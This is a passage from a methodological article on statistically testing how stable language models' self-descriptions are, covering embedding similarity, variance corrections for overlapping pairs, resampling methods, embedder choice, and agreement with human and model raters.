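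Cosine similarity still did better than simpler measures. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the cosine between Sentence-BERT vectors was the best automatic measure of content diversity in Tevet and Berant's tests. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also found that measures based on embeddings, including average cosine, were consistently more accurate than measures based on word overlap across three collections of short generated sentences.

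Writing the versions may be the hardest part. Wibisono and Wang tried to separate the content of news headlines from their style and report that this did not work very well, because "style" mostly captured grammatical structure. A language model that rewrites a self-description might similarly keep its sentence structure but lose its hedges, disclaimer or friendly tone. People should check both the claims and the style of the rewrites before embedding them.

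### How much a model differs from itself

Studies of drift also need a comparison with replication variance, the difference between two runs of the unchanged model. If a model's self-description seems to change after an update or a long conversation, the change matters only if it is larger than this variance. Perrier and Bennett's drift curves did not include this comparison.

For embeddings, a researcher can compare answers from an old and a new version of a model with

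drift = (s_old + s_new)/2 − s_cross

where s_old and s_new are the mean similarities within each version and s_cross is the mean similarity between an old answer and a new one. If both versions draw their answers from the same distribution, the expected drift is 0, however high the embedder's floor is. A cross-version similarity of 0.79 indicates almost no drift if answers within each version score 0.80, but a drift of 0.16 if they score 0.95. Repeating the calculation with two runs of the old version gives the replication variance. A change of style would still count as drift, even if the claims stayed the same.

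Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, used replication variance to study what happens when an agent keeps its persona, memories and rules but runs on a different model. They measured how often the agent followed workplace rules under pressure, not how similar its answers were. Each of three models ran the same 96 scenarios five times, and then again in a fresh session.

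| Comparison | Difference in compliance, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same model, two sessions | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 |
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the agent's behaviour drifted when it switched between Gemma and either of the other models, but not when it switched between GLM and DeepSeek. The evidence for the 2.5-point drift is weak, because the uncertainty range for the difference between DeepSeek's own sessions extends to about 3 points.

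*The Quine Test* (2026) shows why a repeat run may not be enough for comparison. It measures how closely a model's pattern of choices matches its usual pattern after different texts are added to the prompt, where a score of 1 means the patterns are identical. For eight models, simply repeating the test gave scores of 0.959 to 0.991.

| Text added | Grok 4.3 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat test, no change | 0.964 | 0.976 |
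| Expository text, three lengths | 0.965 to 0.968 | 0.914 to 0.971 |
| The model's own self-description | 0.843 | 0.937 |

Grok's self-description changed its choices far more than a repeat test or expository text did. Kimi's self-description also seems to have had an effect when compared only with the repeat test. But some expository texts changed Kimi's choices even more, so the change may have had nothing to do with what the self-description claimed.

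Kang and colleagues also asked each agent beforehand how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. A language model rated the stated commitment to the rules at 4 or 5 out of 5 in every run, whichever model the agent used. The embeddings of those statements might still have differed between models, but the difference could have come from wording, since all the agents promised to follow the rules.

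## When is a difference between two scores more than noise?

Repeating the same ten conversations would produce ten new answers and a slightly different mean pairwise similarity. A difference in score between two prompts, two models, or a set of answers and its baseline means little unless it is larger than this sampling noise. The noise is easy to underestimate because the score is an average over pairs that share answers.

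### Why answers count and pairs do not

Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each answer belongs to nine of them. If the model produces one odd answer, all nine of its cosines fall. An ordinary significance test treats the 45 cosines as independent, although they come from only ten answers.

Let σ² be the variance of the cosines across pairs and N the number of pairs. If the pairs were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/N. But each pair shares an answer with 2(n − 2) other pairs, or 16 when n is ten, and the cosines of pairs that share an answer tend to rise and fall together. The size of this effect is z, the variance of an answer's expected similarity to the others. Expected similarity means the average cosine an answer would have with a very large number of further answers to the same question. It is high for a typical answer and low for an unusual one. With the overlap included,

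variance of the mean = (σ² + 2(n − 2)z) / N.

For a large set this is approximately 4z/n, which depends on the number of answers rather than the number of pairs. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, but halving the standard error still takes four times as many answers. The full formula is safer for small sets. If z is a tenth of σ² and n is ten, the full formula gives 0.058σ², compared with 0.040σ² from the approximation and 0.022σ² from treating the pairs as independent.

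Economists and political scientists know this problem from data on pairs of countries or people. According to *Dyadic Regression* (2019), the usual robust standard errors leave out the dominant part of the variance, and grouping repeated observations of the same pair doesn't correct this omission.

Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, calculated how badly the ordinary test can fail. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true score 95 percent of the time. In Huang's example, each unit takes one value with probability 4/5 and another with probability 1/5, like a chatbot that gives one self-description four times in five and a different one otherwise. The score is the share of pairs that match.

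| Answers | Pairs | Interval contains the true score, pairs treated as independent | Same, shared answers taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 30.7% | 92.8% |
| 80 | 3,160 | 22.0% | 93.2% |
| 160 | 12,720 | 15.7% | 94.0% |

Collecting more answers makes the ordinary interval less reliable, because the interval narrows faster than the real error shrinks. When Huang replaced the overlapping pairs with the same number of independent ones, the ordinary interval contained the true score 95 percent of the time, so the overlap caused the failure.

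The one exception would be if the chatbot gave each of its two self-descriptions exactly half the time. Every answer would then have the same expected similarity to the others, so z would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/N. Huang therefore checks that the shared answers account for at least half of the estimated variance before relying on methods based on 4z/n.

### A published comparison, recalculated

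For the adjective experiment, *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* reports a t of 15.8 for the gap between the self-referential condition (0.657) and the history condition (0.628). The t is the gap divided by its standard error, which was calculated using sample sizes of 9,591 and 8,646 pairs instead of 139 and 132 answers. The version dated 30 October 2025 still contains this test.

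The t value makes a rough correction possible. A gap of 0.029 and a t of 15.8 imply a standard error of 0.0018, and with that many pairs the standard deviation between pairs must be about 0.12. The paper doesn't give z, so the table below uses several illustrative values. It shows the full formula applied to all three comparisons, under the assumption that z is the same share of σ² in both conditions. That share can't exceed 50 percent.

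| z as a share of σ² | t against history (gap 0.029) | t against zero-shot (gap 0.054) | t against conceptual (gap 0.070) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs treated as independent, as published | 15.8 | 35.1 | 38.5 |
| 2% | 6.3 | 13.4 | 15.0 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

A t above about 2 usually counts as significant. The gap over the history condition would not be significant if z were a quarter of σ², while the other two gaps would be significant even at the maximum. It is hard to say which row is realistic, because z is 26 percent of σ² in Huang's two-value example, but the width of the corrected interval in Huang's analysis of a leaderboard of 134 coding systems implies a share of only about 2 percent.

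This correction still treats the answers as independent, although they came from only seven models. If the claim is only about those seven, lasting differences between them are not sampling noise, and the true standard errors could be smaller than those used in the table. But the attractor-state claim is about language models in general, so the sample is seven models from three companies, and collecting more answers from each model would not make it larger.

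### Resampling the answers

A researcher who has the embeddings doesn't need to guess z. The bootstrap estimates the noise by drawing new sets from the answers already collected:

1. Embed every answer once and store the cosine of every pair.
2. From the n answers in one condition, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the cosines over all pairs of draws, leaving out pairs that join an answer to itself.
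4. Do the same for the other condition and subtract one mean from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 2,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the differences is the confidence interval.

Step 3 drops pairs that join an answer to itself, because their cosine is always 1. With ten answers, such pairs make up a tenth of each draw on average. Keeping them would raise a mean of 0.65 to about 0.685, a larger shift than the gap between the self-referential and history conditions.

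The jackknife is quicker and involves no random draws. It recalculates the score with each answer left out in turn. For mean pairwise similarity, this reduces to a short formula. Calculate each answer's average cosine with the other answers, and let d be the standard deviation of those n averages. Then

standard error = 2 × (n − 1)/(n − 2) × d/√n.

If d is 0.04 for ten answers, the standard error is 0.028. Publishing d beside the score would let readers check any comparison. In simulations reported in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013), a related correction for pairs that share a member gave standard errors that quickly approached the true ones as the samples grew.

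### Shuffling the labels

Another approach is to estimate how large a gap would appear if the condition made no difference. The researcher pools the answers from both conditions, reassigns the condition labels at random while keeping the group sizes, and recalculates the gap. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one. The labels must be shuffled among whole answers, because shuffling them among pairs would repeat the original mistake.

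Shuffling tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from one distribution, which is a broader question than whether they are equally stable. For example, two prompts can produce equally consistent answers about quite different things. The bootstrap interval is a better guide to the size of a gap in stability.

If the claim is about models in general, a permutation test has to swap each model's answers as a group. In the adjective experiment, the researcher would toss a coin for each of the seven models to decide whether to swap all its self-referential lists with all its history lists. There are 2⁷, or 128, possible arrangements, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.016. With only seven models, this test cannot produce a p-value like the paper's 10⁻⁵⁵. Swapping by company instead gives only eight arrangements and a minimum p-value of 0.25.

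Schaeffer and colleagues counted observations in this stricter way when they tested whether rewording a prompt made metaphors more varied. They had 750 answers for each topic and wording, but the test treated each of the twelve topics as one observation. The smallest possible two-sided p-value was therefore 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. Most of the increases in embedding diversity reached that minimum, both within single models and in the pooled answers. A language model also counted the distinct ideas in the answers, and that number did not change significantly. The count is uncertain because the rewording also produced more answers that the model couldn't classify. Even so, a difference in cosine similarity can be statistically significant without a detectable difference in content.

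### When questions are the sample

Asking a model "What are you?" a thousand times gives a very precise measure of how stable its answers to that question are. It gives little evidence about the stability of self-descriptions in general, because answers to another question might have a very different score.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that differences between prompts can persist through training. It calculated the mean pairwise similarity of answers to each of 100 prompts after successive training stages. Later stages mostly raised overall similarity, but the ranking of the prompts hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 from one stage to the next. Repeating each prompt more often won't average out differences between prompts. It is better to use more prompts, and to use the same ones in every condition.

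Balani and Panda's main test used one instability score per question, giving 12 observations instead of thousands of pairs. The gap between questions about experience and questions about philosophy had a p-value of 0.007, while the gap between philosophical and verifiable questions was not quite significant, at 0.057. With four questions in each group, ordinary 95 percent intervals for the mean instability run from 0.27 to 0.42 for experience and from 0.18 to 0.20 for philosophy. Shuffling the eight questions between these two groups gives a more cautious p-value of 2/70, or 0.029, the lowest possible with so few questions.

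A model fitted to all 360 answers, with a separate baseline for each question, also gave p-values below 0.001. These p-values are less reliable than they appear if each answer's dissimilarity value came from comparing it with the other answers to the same question, because values calculated from the same answers aren't independent.

What to resample depends on the claim. The table adapts a scheme that Huang proposes for leaderboards.

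| Claim | What to resample |
|---|---|
| These ten answers have a mean similarity of 0.8 | Nothing, because the figure is exact |
| This model answers this question consistently | Answers |
| This model describes itself consistently | Questions, then answers to each question |
| Language models answer this question consistently | Models, then answers from each model |

### Settings that move the score

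Resampling doesn't show how much a result depends on the researcher's settings, such as decoding temperature, which can't always be kept constant. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) collected 100 replies per message from each of four OpenAI models but could set the temperature to 0.7 only where the service allowed it. Differences between models in such a study may partly reflect differences in temperature.

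The number of repetitions affects the noise in mean pairwise similarity but not its expected value. Suppose the similarities between pairs have a standard deviation of 0.12, and the covariance between two pairs that share an answer is a tenth of the variance. A gap between two conditions would then have to exceed about 0.08 to be significant with ten answers each, or about 0.04 with thirty. Scores that compare each answer with the average vector tend to fall as answers are added, because each answer is part of that average. If the mean pairwise similarity is 0.65, such a score is 0.85 for five answers and 0.81 for thirty, so researchers should compare these scores only between sets of equal size.

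A researcher may cap the length of answers, and an embedder may ignore everything past its input limit. Either cut gives more weight to the opening, where stock disclaimers often appear. Shortening the answers could also affect how similar they are. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), models that wrote longer research hypotheses also repeated themselves more, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.68 between length and similarity across 12 models. These correlations don't show that length caused the similarity, but a cap that shortens answers in only one condition would make a comparison hard to interpret.

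Even with one embedder, the similarity score depends on the unit of comparison. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared repeated answers from 18 models. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.90 when the researchers embedded each answer whole, but 0.74 when they matched the answers sentence by sentence.

### Repeating the analysis with several embedders

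The choice of embedder usually affects the level of the scores more than their order. In *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026), all-mpnet gave higher values than text-embedding-3-large on some measures but ranked the methods similarly. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) measured the diversity of creative writing under 60 conditions with three embedders, and the embedders' scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.98.

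If changing the embedder makes little difference for one model's answers, the same may not be true for another's. *Semantic Voting* (2025) used embeddings to choose among a model's answers. Changing the embedder made almost no difference with a small Qwen model, but with a small Llama model, DeBERTa-v3 did markedly worse than the other embedders on some tasks.

Researchers should choose a main embedder before seeing the results, repeat the analysis with at least two others from different developers, and publish all the gaps with their intervals. They should calculate each gap within one embedder, since embedders' scales differ. If the sign of the gap changes with the embedder, the comparison is unresolved.

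Agreement among embedders is limited evidence that a difference is real. They all process the same answers, so an unrepresentative sample of answers affects every result, and they can also share a blind spot. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested whether cosine distance could detect different approaches to a mathematics problem beyond obvious differences in wording. None of the four embedders it tested, two general-purpose and two designed for computer code, did so reliably.

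## Do the scores agree with human readers?

Embedding similarity agrees well with human judgment on standard tests of short sentences, but it hardly agreed in the one study that seems to have checked it on AI self-descriptions.

The standard tests correlate cosines with people's ratings of sentence pairs, as Reimers and Gurevych did for Sentence-BERT. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) lists ten collections of sentence pairs for this purpose. *TextME* (2026) reports correlations of 0.87 and 0.92 for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 embedders on the most widely used collection.

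*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gave people the same tests. Two annotators rated 30 to 50 sentence pairs from each of four English collections. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.831 with the published ones, compared with 0.835 for a small embedder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and 0.885 for the best embedder. By this measure, even a small embedder rates sentence pairs about as well as a person does.

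### Why good test results may not carry over

The test sentences are much shorter than most self-descriptions. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, found that texts in seven of nine English collections average 9 to 11 words. The longest texts are in a set of news articles that average 461 words. On this set the largest Qwen3 embedder had a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.885 on the most widely used set of short sentences. Length may not be the only reason for the lower correlation, since El Assadi and colleagues found faulty texts in the Russian part of the same news collection.

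Embedders also score better on familiar wording. When Frank and Afli had a language model reword the test sentences, the average score of five embedders fell by 3.9 points. The largest Qwen3 embedder's score fell by 14 points on one collection, although some of the rewording may have changed the meaning.

The tests are also easier because their pairs range from unrelated to equivalent, so an embedder can do well by recognising the topic. Ten answers to "What are you?" all share a topic. If r is the correlation over the full range of pairs, and the cosines in a narrower set have only u times the original standard deviation, a standard formula gives

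correlation in the narrower set = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For illustration, if r is 0.85 and u is 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.44, even though the embedder is no worse at its task.

### Repeated answers to ordinary questions

In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison on repeated chatbot answers. They took 50 questions about short stories and 50 prompts from real users, and had one of three open-weight models answer each ten times. They then recruited 2,976 people to rate how similar the answers were, with at least five ratings for each pair.

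Similarity scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model from 2018, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ratings. BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, did almost as well at 0.74. The results varied a good deal by model and type of prompt.

| Model and prompts | Average answer, in tokens | Embedder's correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, story questions | 19 | 0.91 |
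| Gemma, story questions | 19 | 0.82 |
| Gemma, real prompts | 37 | 0.68 |
| Llama, real prompts | 46 | 0.70 |
| Mistral, story questions | 49 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, real prompts | 134 | 0.51 |

Agreement was lower in the sets with longer answers. Mistral wrote the two sets with the longest answers, so something else about its answers could be responsible. But a typical self-description is closer in length to Mistral's 134 tokens than to the 19 at the top of the table.

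Averaging helped a little. When Wu and colleagues scored each answer by its average similarity to the other nine, the best method reached a correlation of 0.80. This result is relevant to mean pairwise similarity because that is also an average. But it doesn't cover self-descriptions, because Wu and colleagues removed nine of the real prompts for being about the model itself.

### Human ratings of self-descriptions

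*Simulated Selfhood in LLMs* (de Lima Prestes, 2026) seems to be the only study that has compared cosine similarity with people's ratings of AI self-descriptions. It used five open-weight chat models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters: TinyLlama, Hermes 3, StableLM Zephyr, Mistral 7B Instruct and OpenChat 3.5. Each model answered 21 questions about its identity, consciousness, memory, agency, embodiment, morality and introspection. It answered every question ten times at each of three temperatures (0.2, 0.7 and 1.0), always in a fresh conversation. This produced 3,150 answers of at most 100 tokens each.

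Ten annotators, with backgrounds such as philosophy, law, education and software testing, each rated the same 80 pairs of answers. For each pair, they saw the question and two answers from one model, and rated how consistently the model described itself, from 1 (strongly inconsistent) to 5 (fully consistent). Their instructions were to ignore factual accuracy, fluency and writing quality.

The study compared the average ratings with four automatic measures of the same pairs. The embedder was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which did as well as people on the English sentence tests. Two of the measures came from a natural language inference (NLI) model.

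| Automatic measure | Rank correlation with ratings | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.070 | −0.15 to 0.29 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.081 | −0.14 to 0.30 |
| Absence of contradiction | 0.705 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| Entailment | 0.797 | 0.70 to 0.87 |

The intervals come from a standard approximation for 80 independent pairs, not from the preprint. They are probably too narrow, because pairs from the same model and question aren't fully independent. Even so, the intervals for cosine and for the two NLI measures are far apart.

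A correlation of 0.081 is almost useless for comparing pairs. If the scores were normally distributed, cosine similarity would rank two randomly chosen pairs in the same order as the annotators about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 80 percent for entailment.

Disagreement among the annotators can't explain the weak result. A single annotator's ratings had a reliability of 0.564, but averaging over ten annotators raised this to 0.928. Dividing the cosine's correlation by √0.928 corrects for the remaining noise and gives 0.084.

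### How much weight can the result bear?

The study's annotators rated consistency, which is different from similarity. "I learned from text" and "I have no body" are consistent but not very similar, so a low similarity score for them could be correct. The low correlation therefore shows that cosine similarity was a poor measure of consistency, but not how well it would have matched ratings of similarity. However, the annotators seem to have wanted more than an absence of contradiction, because entailment matched their ratings somewhat better.

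The choice of pairs may also have raised the correlations. The 80 pairs covered 17 of the 21 questions, with extra pairs about identity, and deliberately included clearly consistent, clearly inconsistent and intermediate cases. Including many clear cases tends to raise the correlation of any measure that can recognise them. The preprint gives no rule for the selection, and if the NLI labels influenced which cases seemed clear, those labels would also have an unfair advantage.

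Combining different questions may have lowered cosine similarity's agreement with human readers. At a temperature of 0.7, the mean similarity was about 0.45 for identity questions and 0.72 for introspection questions. For example, consistent pairs might score 0.6 and inconsistent ones 0.4 on identity, but 0.8 and 0.6 on introspection. Cosine similarity would then separate the pairs perfectly within each subject, but in the combined data a score of 0.6 could belong to either a consistent or an inconsistent pair. The annotated pairs are public, so other researchers could check for this, although there are only 80 pairs, or about five per question.

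The preprint's text also disagrees with its heatmap in two places. The text describes identity as one of the subjects with the highest similarity, but in the heatmap identity has the lowest average of the seven. The text also calls introspection particularly prone to contradiction, though it has the fewest contradictions on average in the heatmap. These errors don't affect the correlations with human ratings, but they are a reason to want an independent check.

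The study has a single author, who tested small, fairly old models with one small embedder. An earlier version, de Lima Prestes (2025), had no human ratings and was already under review at a journal. The archive's record for de Lima Prestes (2026) still lists it as a preprint, and no journal version seems to have appeared.

Two studies on other subjects support the result for entailment. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022), entailment correlated most strongly with people's judgments of consistency. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) found the same when three volunteers labelled a sample of 100 pairs of answers to paraphrased questions.

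| Study | People judged | Word overlap | Embedding measure | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* | Consistency | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* | Consistency | 0.26 | | 0.73 |
| Wu and colleagues | Similarity | 0.74 | 0.75 | |
| de Lima Prestes | Consistency of self-description | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

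The correlations with human judgments are close together for entailment but range from 0.08 to 0.75 for embedding measures. A correlation near zero may therefore be specific to this embedder, these answers or this choice of pairs. But both consistency studies that included an embedding measure found that entailment matched human judgments better than the embedding measure did.

### When the two measures move in opposite directions

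The temperature experiment shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In this table, logical consistency is the share of pairs that the NLI model did not label as contradictions.

| Model | Mean cosine at 0.2 | Mean cosine at 1.0 | Logical consistency at 0.2 | Logical consistency at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM Zephyr | 0.848 | 0.685 | 0.838 | 0.920 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.817 | 0.698 | 0.868 | 0.773 |
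| OpenChat | 0.716 | 0.534 | 0.707 | 0.715 |
| Hermes 3 | 0.706 | 0.523 | 0.847 | 0.799 |
| TinyLlama | 0.650 | 0.415 | 0.808 | 0.657 |

Cosine similarity fell for all five models as the temperature rose, as expected when word choice becomes more random. Logical consistency fell for three models, hardly changed for OpenChat, and rose for StableLM, whose share of contradictory pairs dropped from 16 to 8 percent. The two measures therefore support opposite conclusions about whether StableLM's self-description became more or less stable.

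In this case cosine similarity may have been the better guide. According to the preprint, StableLM often changed persona from one answer to the next even when it had few contradictions. If a model called itself a teacher in one answer and wrote about a love of hiking in another, an NLI model could label the pair neutral, and neutral pairs count as consistent. Answers on unrelated subjects can therefore improve the contradiction-based score. Entailment would be a stricter test, but the published temperature results don't include it.

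The two measures agreed more closely on how the models ranked than on how StableLM responded to temperature. Across the five models, the rank correlations between the measures were 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 at the three temperatures. These figures are very uncertain because there were only five models, and nobody collected human ratings of whole models to show which ranking was right.

### What to ask the raters

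A better study would first separate three questions that are easy to confuse. The answers below follow from the ordinary meaning of the sentences.

| Pair | Similar in meaning? | Same claim? | Could both be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have feelings." / "I have no feelings." | Partly | No | No |
| "I learned from text." / "I have no body." | Hardly | No | Yes |
| "I forget each conversation." / "I remember nothing from earlier chats." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

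The middle question comes closest to measuring stability, and the last one catches contradictions. Researchers could ask raters both and compare cosine similarity with each set of ratings. For long answers, raters could mark the claims in each and then judge how many the two answers share, which would make it harder to rate on general impression.

Three people rated the stance of 200 chatbot answers for *Framing the Narrative* (2026), and one seems to have chosen "neutral" by default when an answer hedged or avoided a clear position. A separate "no clear claim" option would distinguish these answers from ones that take a middle position.

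### Are the raters influenced by style too?

People may also rate two answers as more alike because both sound like a chatbot. If so, shared disclaimers and tone could raise both the human ratings and the cosine similarity, and agreement between the two would be no evidence that either measures whether the answers make the same claims.

A researcher can test whether style influences human ratings by rewording every answer in plain language, then showing the originals to half the raters and the reworded versions to the other half. If raters judge the pairs less similar without the shared disclaimers and phrasing, style influenced the original ratings.

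A rewording must preserve the original's claims, and a general similarity rating is too weak a check. Frank and Afli decided in advance to accept paraphrases in other languages if people rated them at least 3 out of 5 on average. On the usual scale, two texts can score a 3 and still differ in meaning in an important way. That may be good enough for testing embedders, but in a self-description the difference could be whether the model claims to have feelings. Someone should compare the claims in each rewording with those in the original.

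Human raters could also judge the versions from the two-by-two test of claims and style. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) used a similar design to check an automatic measure, replacing words, restructuring sentences or changing the meaning. Changes in meaning generally produced the highest inconsistency scores, as they should with a good measure. The human ratings would show whether people also respond most to changes in meaning.

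A statistical check is possible as well. Suppose cosine similarity and human ratings have a correlation of 0.50, while a separate measure of shared style has correlations of 0.70 with the cosine and 0.60 with the ratings. Holding style constant leaves

(0.50 − 0.70 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.60²)) = 0.14.

Most of the apparent agreement would then come from style. This calculation is only as accurate as the style measure, and existing style embedders also respond to content.

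*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that people's evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Raters should therefore not know which model wrote an answer, which condition it came from, or what score it received.

### Choosing the pairs

Grouping the pairs by cosine similarity and NLI label and sampling from every group is better than sampling at random. A random sample could consist almost entirely of similar answers that agree, which would show little about when the score fails. The most useful pairs are the ones where the two measures disagree, such as a contradiction with a high cosine or an entailment with a low one.

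If the sample of answer pairs doesn't represent the full set, the correlation between similarity scores and human ratings may be too high or too low. Weighting each pair to reflect how common its group is in the full set can correct for this. Calculating the correlation separately for each question also helps, because researchers compare repeated answers to the same question.

The number of pairs matters more than the number of raters. The table shows ways to divide 800 ratings between the two if one rater's reliability is 0.564, as in the self-description study. The third column is the highest correlation that a perfect measure could be expected to have with the average rating.

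| Raters per pair | Pairs | Highest expected correlation | Margin of error for a correlation near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 0.96 | ±0.22 |
| 5 | 160 | 0.93 | ±0.16 |
| 3 | 266 | 0.89 | ±0.12 |
| 1 | 800 | 0.75 | ±0.07 |

Three raters per pair would have almost halved the uncertainty for the same amount of work, with only a small loss of reliability. A single rater per pair would be riskier because nobody could estimate how much raters disagree.

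### Measuring agreement among raters

Raw agreement can look impressive when one answer is much more common than the others. If two raters each call 90 percent of pairs consistent at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models that rate medical text, reports a raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of only 0.59 for one dataset, which corresponds to a chance agreement of about 0.51.

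Basic kappa treats all disagreements equally. Krippendorff's alpha is more suitable for a five-point scale because it can treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. Alpha was 0.553 for the ten annotators in the self-description study, which indicates moderate agreement. The higher figure of 0.928 is the reliability of their average rating, so it doesn't mean that any two of them would usually agree.

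Low agreement among raters can also reveal a problem with the question. El Assadi and colleagues found that embedders most clearly outperformed people on tasks where people disagreed with each other, and suspect that the embedders had learned arbitrary labelling patterns. If raters can't agree on whether two self-descriptions make the same claims, a high correlation between the similarity scores and the raters' average would be hard to interpret.

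### Language models as substitute raters

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to judge answers instead. El Assadi and colleagues had nine language models rate sentence similarity using the same instructions they gave people. The best model's ratings correlated with published ratings almost as well as the people's did (0.750 versus 0.765). Both figures are averages across four English collections, one Arabic and one Russian, so they don't show how the models compare with people on English alone.

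Frank and Afli tested three open-weight models as judges and found that they agreed less with human readers on longer texts. The correlation was about 0.8 for sentences of fewer than ten words and 0.64 for texts of twenty words or more. In one collection, it was only 0.32 for the longer texts.

Language models seem to agree with people more when the question is specific. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable chatbot behaviour, six people and a language model judged whether answers broke a given rule. The model agreed with the people 87 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, about as well as the people agreed with each other. "Does either answer deny having feelings?" is similarly concrete, but "How consistent are these self-descriptions?" is closer to the interpretive ratings studied in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026). That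 paper found generally modest correlations between a language model's ratings and people's, and it compared only five models, too few for even the highest correlations to be statistically significant.

A model judge can also seem better than it is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from chatbots and agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.40 on one quality. Two language models had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average. Averaging removes some of each expert's errors, which makes the average easier to match, so the higher kappas don't show that the models are better judges than the experts. Comparing a model with one expert at a time would be fairer.

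A judge that gives the same rating every time may still disagree with human readers. For example, it could always mistake a shared disclaimer for a shared claim. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two language models with nine human raters and treats a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

Self-descriptions are especially hard for model judges to assess because the judges may share the tendencies they are supposed to detect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared 25 language models' answers to a questionnaire about their own behaviour with ratings of samples of that behaviour by 151 people and three language models. On responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings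 but only 0.18 with people's. Controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the association with the judges' ratings. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive because the sample was small and the difference only just significant.

The model judges' ratings of wordiness also correlated more strongly with word count than people's ratings did (0.87 compared with 0.44). Wordiness and length are naturally related, but these judges would be a poor choice for checking whether cosine similarity depends on length. Agreement among several model judges wouldn't expose the problem if they all had the same bias.

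Language models could still rate the thousands of pairs that people don't have time for. A researcher would first have people and the model rate the same few hundred pairs, including the reworded answers, and check the model's errors separately for each condition. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the model judge rated text from GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did and text from Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference between those gaps wasn't statistically significant, but a real bias of that kind could make one model's self-descriptions look more stable than another's.
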